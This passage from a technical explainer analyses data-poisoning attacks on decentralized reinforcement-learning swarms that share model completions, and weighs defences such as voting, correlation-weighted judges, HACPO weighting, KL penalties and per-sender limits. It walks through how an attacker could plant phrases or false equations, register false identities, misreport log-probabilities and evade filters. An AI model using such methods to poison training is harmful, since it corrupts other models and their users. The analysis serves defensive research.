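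Ordinary training is a bigger problem for a swarm. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, the test detected the change more than half the time after 42 updates, even when the model was trained on programming tasks and tested on continuing Wikipedia passages. Their learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 10⁻⁶. Zhang and colleagues use the same rate to train models on each other's completions, and Blagoev and colleagues use one 20 times as high. GRPO may change a model differently from fine-tuning on fixed text, but honest participants would probably soon fail the test.

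A receiver could look for a participant whose outputs have shifted much further than the others', but a large shift doesn't imply harm. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the official one about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. On a programming benchmark, differences between the services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. If poisoned text has already spread, the honest participants' outputs will have shifted in the same direction as the attacker's.

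The comparison also needs clean early answers, because a participant that submits poisoned text from the start will show no sudden change. An attacker may recognise the fixed prompts and answer them honestly. The receiver could use ordinary completions instead, but the test compares only answers to the same prompt, and participants in vertical training may never repeat a prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the tested model. The tester generates about 100 answers with a reference model and ranks the tested model's answer among them by probability. Over many prompts, the ranks should be evenly spread if the two models are the same. To compare a participant with its earlier self this way, a receiver would need the participant's old weights.

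### Comparing answers across participants

In horizontal training, several participants answer the same question, so a receiver can see which answers agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested how well agreement identifies correct answers. The task was to choose from 12 candidate answers to a problem, all written by Qwen3-235B. Four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, each solved the problem once without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer won.

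| Benchmark | Most common of one model's answers | Most common across four models | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The AIME figures come from only 30 problems. Agreement worked well in maths because different models made different mistakes, while the correct answer was the same for all.

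Comparing final answers could help a swarm that works on questions without known answers. It adds nothing where the reward rule already checks the final answer, because poisoned completions also give the correct one. The receiver would have to compare the reasoning instead. If eleven solutions contain 2 + 2 = 4 and one contains 2 + 2 = 5, or if only one program loads a particular library, the odd one deserves a closer look. Liu didn't test this. A correct solution that uses a method found in no other solution would also stand out, and it may be the most useful one for training.

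### Correlated errors

Agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Liu gives a formula for the probability that all M models agree on one wrong answer:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here a is the models' average accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The parameter s is the probability that a model, when it is wrong, gives the wrong answer that the other models also tend to give. Suppose that four models are each right 70% of the time and that s is 0.5. If their errors are independent, they all agree on a wrong answer in about 0.05% of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, they do so in about 0.4% of cases. Four copies of one deterministic model have a correlation of 1 and always make the same mistake, so they agree on a wrong answer in 30% of cases.

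The measured rate was zero on the AIME problems, 3% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Other studies of multiple-choice questions also found that models often agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. In a second set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither.

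Such errors can make a vote less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was correct on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These results conflict with Liu's less than they seem to. Mistakes are less likely to coincide on a maths problem, which has almost unlimited wrong answers, than on a multiple-choice question, which has only a few. But deliberately planted errors can still coincide, because honest participants who have all learned from an attack that 2 and 2 make 5 will agree on that answer.

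Correlation matters for judge models as well. A receiver might ask several judges about each completion and accept the majority's verdict. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. They tested panels on 400 pairs of answers, in which the judges had to pick the better one.

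| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Average correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each (10 judges) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (3 judges) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones (11 judges) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet their verdicts together provide less evidence than one and a half independent judges would. This effective number of judges measures how much confidence a receiver gains when the judges agree. If all three models accept a poisoned completion, the second and third verdicts add little to the first. Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote, and these three models were still the most accurate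 panel.

### False identities

One person can also take part under many names, which is called a *Sybil attack*. If ten honest participants vote on which completions to trust and an attacker registers eleven accounts, the attacker wins every vote. Identical voters have a correlation of 1, so the formula for the effective number of judges gives an n_eff of 1 however many accounts the attacker registers. But a receiver that only counts votes treats the eleven accounts as eleven independent opinions.

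An attacker can also use false names to increase the amount of poisoned text. Blagoev and colleagues point out that only the share of malicious completions matters, not the number of participants. In their four-participant set-up, two extra accounts would raise the attacker's share from a quarter to half.

A swarm can make registering under several names less useful by tying each participant's influence to something that is hard to duplicate, such as a deposit or a verified identity. Deposits limit an attacker to the votes they can pay for, but give wealthy participants more influence.

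Another option is to give less weight to judges that usually agree. Hossain and colleagues test a score that divides the number of judges on the winning side by the square root of the sum of all correlations among them, including each judge's correlation of 1 with itself. Eight independent judges score 8/√8, or about 2.8, while eight identical ones score 8/√64, or 1. The correlations have to be measured on examples with trusted answers. An attacker who controls several accounts can make their answers vary on ordinary examples and agree only on the cases that matter to the attack. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors concentrated among a few judges lowered the measured correlation while making the majority less reliable.

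The discount would also affect honest participants who run the same popular model. Eight strangers with identical copies of Qwen may make almost the same mistakes, so a receiver who sees only their answers may be unable to tell them from one person with eight accounts.

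## Can participants limit the harm without identifying the attacker?

A receiver that can't tell eight honest strangers from one person with eight accounts must still decide how much to learn from their completions. When participants run different models, a low log-likelihood is weak evidence about a sender's intent. It is more useful for deciding how much to learn, because training a model on text it assigns low probability can be unstable, regardless of who wrote the text or why.

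### How HACPO weights another model's completions

In HACPO, Zhang and colleagues correct separately for differences in ability and in token probabilities.

Ability matters because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If a strong and a weak model share a group, the strong one's successes raise the average, and the weak one's attempts look worse than they are for a model of its level. HACPO therefore calculates a separate baseline for each learner k:

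$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{nG} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{P_k}{P_j}\, R(y_i^{(j)})$$

Here n is the number of participants, G is the number of completions each supplies, and P_k is participant k's average reward over the current batch of prompts. The factor P_k/P_j scales partner j's rewards to the learner's level. The advantage A is the reward minus μ_k, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards in the group. HACPO then multiplies the advantage of each of partner j's completions by P_j/P_k, so the learner takes larger steps towards a stronger partner's solutions and smaller steps towards a weaker partner's.

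The correction for token probabilities uses the importance ratio, which comes from *importance sampling*, a way to estimate an average for one distribution using samples from another. In the example with "So", "Thus" and "Hence", the generator writes "So" twice as often as the reference model would, so each "So" should count half, and each "Thus" double. These factors multiply over a whole text, so the mean squared weight grows from 1.45 for one word to about 10³² for 200 words, and a handful of texts would dominate the update. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the average ratio per token, s.

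The complete term for a partner's completion is

$$\text{clip}\big(s,\; 1 - \delta + m\,\delta_{\text{step}},\; 1\big) \cdot s^{\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_j}{P_k} \cdot A$$

During the update, the program treats the factor s^α as a fixed number. The clip function replaces any s outside its range with the nearest limit. That limit is a constant, so a clipped completion does not change the learner's weights.

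Zhang and colleagues raise the lower limit within each round, which they call *stepwise clipping*. Here m counts the updates already made in the round, and typically δ = 0.2 and δ_step = 0.025. With two updates per round, the limit is 0.8 for the first and 0.825 for the second. The learner's own completions have a much narrower allowed range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004, and more of them fall outside it as the round goes on, so without the rising limit, partners' completions could dominate the later updates.

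Suppose a learner and a stronger partner each submit four completions for the ticket problem. The learner's average reward over the batch is 0.4 and the partner's is 0.8. On this problem, one of the learner's completions and three of the partner's are correct. The calculation for one of the partner's correct completions, with s = 0.9 and α = 1, is as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
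| Learner's baseline | (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 8 | 0.3125 |
| Advantage | (1 − 0.3125) / 0.5 | 1.375 |
| After weighting by ability | 1.375 × 0.8 / 0.4 | 2.75 |
| After weighting by probability | 2.75 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 2.23 |

The learner's own correct completion keeps a weight of about 1.375. If the learner pooled all eight completions, every correct one would have an advantage of 1. A partner's completion with s = 0.7 would have no effect, because 0.7 is below the lower limit.

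Setting the limit at 0.8 would exclude about 70% of the honest responses that Liu and colleagues scored for their Qwen and Phi models.

### Damage from honest partners

Zhang and colleagues compared HACPO with naive sharing, in which two models pool their completions without any of these corrections. They averaged the scores over seven maths benchmarks.

| Model | Partner | Before training | Naive sharing | Trained alone (GSPO) | HACPO |
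|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.635 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 0.789 | 0.691 | 0.799 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.338 | 0.425 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.338 | 0.407 | 0.467 | 0.496 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.441 | 0.583 | 0.606 | 0.630 |

Naive sharing left both models in the first pair worse than before training, so a receiver that blamed the sender would accuse an innocent participant. The receiver might also miss an attacker, because the irrelevant phrase lowered honest models' rewards only slightly.

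The corrections determined whether sharing harmed or helped this pair, but the naive results are less certain than the others. Zhang and colleagues repeated HACPO and solo training with five random seeds for one pair on one benchmark, and HACPO did better every time. They don't report repeating naive sharing in this way. Their tables also list the same seven naive scores for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct with two different partners, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

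HACPO also worked with three models from different families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Each scored 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points higher on average than when it trained alone on three times as many of its own completions. No experiment had more than three participants, so it is unclear how the method would behave in a large swarm.

### How an attacker could exploit the corrections

Zhang and colleagues did not design HACPO as a defence or test it against attackers, and some of its corrections could help an attacker.

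An attacker who knows the answers can be correct every time, which makes it look like the most capable participant. If the partner in the example submits four correct but poisoned completions and has an average reward of 1, the ability weight rises from 2 to 2.5. With the same s and α, each poisoned completion has a final weight of about 2.82. With simple pooling, it would have an advantage of 0.77, because five of the eight completions are now correct. HACPO would give the poisoned text more than three times as much influence as simple pooling would.

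A receiver could cap the ability weight at 1, but an experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a weak model would then lose much of the benefit of a strong partner. When they removed the weight but kept the separate baselines, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average fell from 0.493 to 0.462, while its stronger partner's hardly changed.

The importance ratio has a different weakness, because the receiver has to trust the sender's figure for the denominator unless the sender reveals its weights. Suppose the learner gives a completion an average log-probability of −0.60 per token and the sender's true figure is −0.49, so the ratio is about 0.90. If the sender reports −0.59, the ratio rises to 0.99 and the completion gets almost full weight. If it reports less than −0.60, the ratio goes above 1 and clipping removes the completion. The attacker therefore has to report a figure within a range of about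 0.22 nats per token, which should be easy if it can run a model similar to the learner's.

Even an accurate report can fail to expose an inserted phrase. If the attacker types "All hail to the thief" into an ordinary solution, both models probably assign the phrase a very low probability, so most of its effect cancels out in the ratio. But Dana's corrupted model assigns the phrase a high probability. If the phrase lowers the learner's log-probability for a 700-token solution by 46.8 nats, as in the earlier example, the ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.84. With α = 1, her completion still has about 87% of the influence it would have had without the phrase.

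### Sharing less than the whole completion

Participants can also limit an attacker by exchanging less. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published *Mutual Reinforcement Learning*, a framework in which different models train at the same time and exchange selected information. They compared three kinds of exchange with ordinary GRPO, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems.

| What the learner gets | How it uses this | Extra tokens to process | Result compared with training alone |
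|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' completions | Trains on them, with corrected importance ratios | As many as in the whole batch | Lower average accuracy |
| Partners' rewards | Adjusts the advantages of its own completions | None | Similar or slightly better |
| Partners' successes | Trains on one correct solution if all its own attempts fail | 0.65% of the batch | 1.0 and 3.8 points better |

Sharing completions did much worse without the corrected ratios. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's final accuracy was 58% instead of 69%. Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached about 54% and then fell to 46%. These results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that honest text from another model can do harm. But the corrections in this experiment were simpler than HACPO's, so the results don't show that sharing completions is always worse than training alone.

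Liu and colleagues included no attackers either, but the design of each exchange determines what an attacker could influence.

Completions expose the learner to every word the sender writes. Clipping limits how strongly a completion affects the update, but it doesn't remove poisoned words from a completion that passes.

Rewards contain no text, and each model trains only on its own completions, so an attacker can't directly teach a phrase that the honest models never write. It can still change which of their own habits they reinforce. Suppose a learner gets one of four answers right and simply pools its rewards with four from a partner. The correct answer's advantage is 0.77 if the partner reports four successes and 2.65 if it reports four failures. In a test of the actual method, partners' rewards reversed the sign of the learner's advantage on 8–10% of prompts for two Qwen models, and on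 16–31% for a Qwen and a Phi model. A receiver that also gets the completions can check the reported rewards without training on the text.

**Successes** again expose the learner to a whole text, though far less often. In this exchange, called *Success-Gated Transfer*, the learner trains on at most one partner's solution per prompt, and only if all five of its own attempts fail. It adds the following term to its GRPO loss:

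$$0.1 \times \big(-\log \pi(y^* \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the learner's model and y* is a randomly chosen correct solution from a partner. The experiments averaged the logarithm over the solution's tokens. Lowering this loss makes every token of the solution more probable, including those in an irrelevant phrase. Unlike HACPO, the method doesn't give less weight to improbable text.

An attacker who always knows the answer would have the most influence on hard problems. Suppose there are two honest partners and one attacker, each producing five completions. If honest models solve a problem 2% of the time, the learner fails all five of its own attempts in 90% of cases, and it then copies the attacker's solution about 97% of the time. If honest models solve the problem half the time, the learner needs help in only 3% of cases, and the attacker supplies about half of the solutions it copies.

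Even correct and honest solutions can harm a model that copies them indiscriminately. In another test, Liu and colleagues first trained both models separately, then fine-tuned each on the other's successful solutions. Accuracy was 8.1 and 6.9 points lower than after GRPO alone. They attribute the drop to the missing GRPO updates, which otherwise keep a model close to its own way of reasoning, and to copying solutions for problems the model could already solve.

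Success-Gated Transfer also worked between model families. With Llama and Ministral models, its scores were 10 to 30 points higher than those of ordinary GRPO on several question-answering benchmarks. Part of this gain may come from better formatting, because answers count only if they are in the required box and match exactly. Liu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences, such as the 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could be due to chance.

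### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

GRPO can subtract a penalty from the training objective to keep the trained model close to its starting version. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, multiplied by a weight β. In principle, a model that stays close to its original behaviour can't learn to praise thieves in every solution.

Blagoev and colleagues repeated the irrelevant-phrase attack with the penalty weight β set to 0.01 and 0.1. The penalty gave minimal protection at either value, and it impaired useful learning when there was no attack. It also requires memory for a second model.

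A rough calculation suggests why. For a token that the model now writes with probability π and originally wrote with probability π₀, the reward and the penalty together push with a strength of about

$$A - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

Suppose that the poisoned completion has an advantage of 1.73 and that training has made a word in the phrase 2,400 times more probable (7.8 nats). The penalty reduces the push from 1.73 to 1.65 with β = 0.01, and to 0.95 with β = 0.1, so the model still learns the phrase. The penalty has even less effect on a false equation. If the probability of a 5 after "2 + 2 =" rises from 1 in 21 to almost 1, the change is only 3 nats, and the stronger penalty reduces the push to 1.43.

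A weight of about 0.22 would cancel the push towards the phrase in this example. But the penalty depends only on how far a probability has moved, so it would also cancel the push towards a useful habit that had changed by the same amount and had the same advantage. Models in these experiments start out writing mostly gibberish, so they need large changes to learn the task.

### Filtering out unusual rewards

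In *federated learning*, where participants train a shared model on their own data, some defences discard contributions that differ too much from the others. A similar rule for GRPO would discard completions whose rewards are far from the group's average. Blagoev and colleagues reject such filters because filtering removes the rare successes that a model needs early in training.

In a group of 12 with a single correct completion, that completion has an advantage of 3.32. With two correct completions, each has 2.24, and with three, each has 1.73. A filter that discards completions with advantages beyond 2 removes the correct answers from groups that have only one or two. The remaining completions are all wrong, so the group produces no update. If models solve a problem 2% of the time, the filter would eliminate about 99% of the groups they could learn from. If they solve it half the time,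 the filter affects only about 4% of groups.

The filter would not stop the attacks in the main experiments. If a malicious participant supplies three of the 12 completions and all the others fail, the malicious completions have an advantage of 1.73 and pass the filter. In the half-poisoned groups of the false-equation attack, the poisoned completions have an advantage of only 1, so they pass too. An attacker can therefore evade the filter by submitting the poison several times, yet the filter would discard an honest participant's answer if it were the only correct one in the group.

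### Limits on each sender's share

A receiver can also limit how many completions it accepts from one sender. Blagoev and colleagues did not test such limits, but their analysis helps to estimate the effect. If a share f of a group is poisoned and correct, and all other completions are wrong, the combined effect of the poisoned ones is proportional to

$$f \cdot \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} = \sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

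The effect of poisoned completions is greatest when they make up half the group. Reducing their share from a quarter to a twelfth lowers the effect only from 0.43 to 0.28, because success becomes rarer in the group and each remaining poisoned completion gets a larger advantage. Limiting their share works better when honest participants often succeed. If 40% of honest completions are correct, the same reduction lowers the effect from about 0.23 to 0.09.

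The limit may work better in practice than these figures suggest, since a single poisoned completion per group of 12 had very little success in the test mentioned earlier, though that test covered only the irrelevant phrase.

The limit has to apply within each group. In vertical training, reducing an attacker's share of the total leaves its poisoned groups unchanged, which probably explains why the false-equation attack hardly weakened when fewer participants were malicious. This protection would require horizontal training, which would also stop attackers from choosing questions that suit them.

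A limit of one completion per sender in a group of 12 completions requires at least 12 participants, and it restricts the best contributor as much as an attacker. A receiver could also limit the total share of external completions, but Amico and colleagues got the highest rewards when half of the completions came from other participants, so a strict limit would lose some of the benefit. Limits on individual senders also fail if one person can easily register many accounts.

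### Limits on length

To counter the excessive-length attack, Blagoev and colleagues recommend setting a maximum output length for each task. This caps the waste, and enforcing it requires neither the generator's weights nor a judge.

The attack can still succeed below that bound. In the main experiments, the honest models' answers more than doubled in length even though the prompt and answer together were limited to 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit to 1,280 or 1,536 tokens did not make the answers much longer, so the length of the solutions the attacker could find by sampling probably limited the attack. If honest solutions average 200 tokens but a few need 400, a 400-token limit allows all of them but also lets an attacker double the average.

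A tighter limit removes honest solutions to harder problems, which often need more steps. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with a maximum of 4,096 tokens per answer but allowed 8,192 in their main tests because some competition problems were so complex. A swarm that handles mixed tasks would need a separate limit for each task, and somebody would have to revise the limits as the models learn to solve harder problems.

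Participants can also prefer the shortest of several correct solutions. The software by Liu and colleagues can choose a partner's correct solution this way instead of at random. This rule passes over an overlong solution whenever a shorter correct one is available, without needing a fixed maximum length. But if only the attacker has solved a problem, there is no shorter solution to choose, and on other problems the learner may copy answers that skip useful steps.
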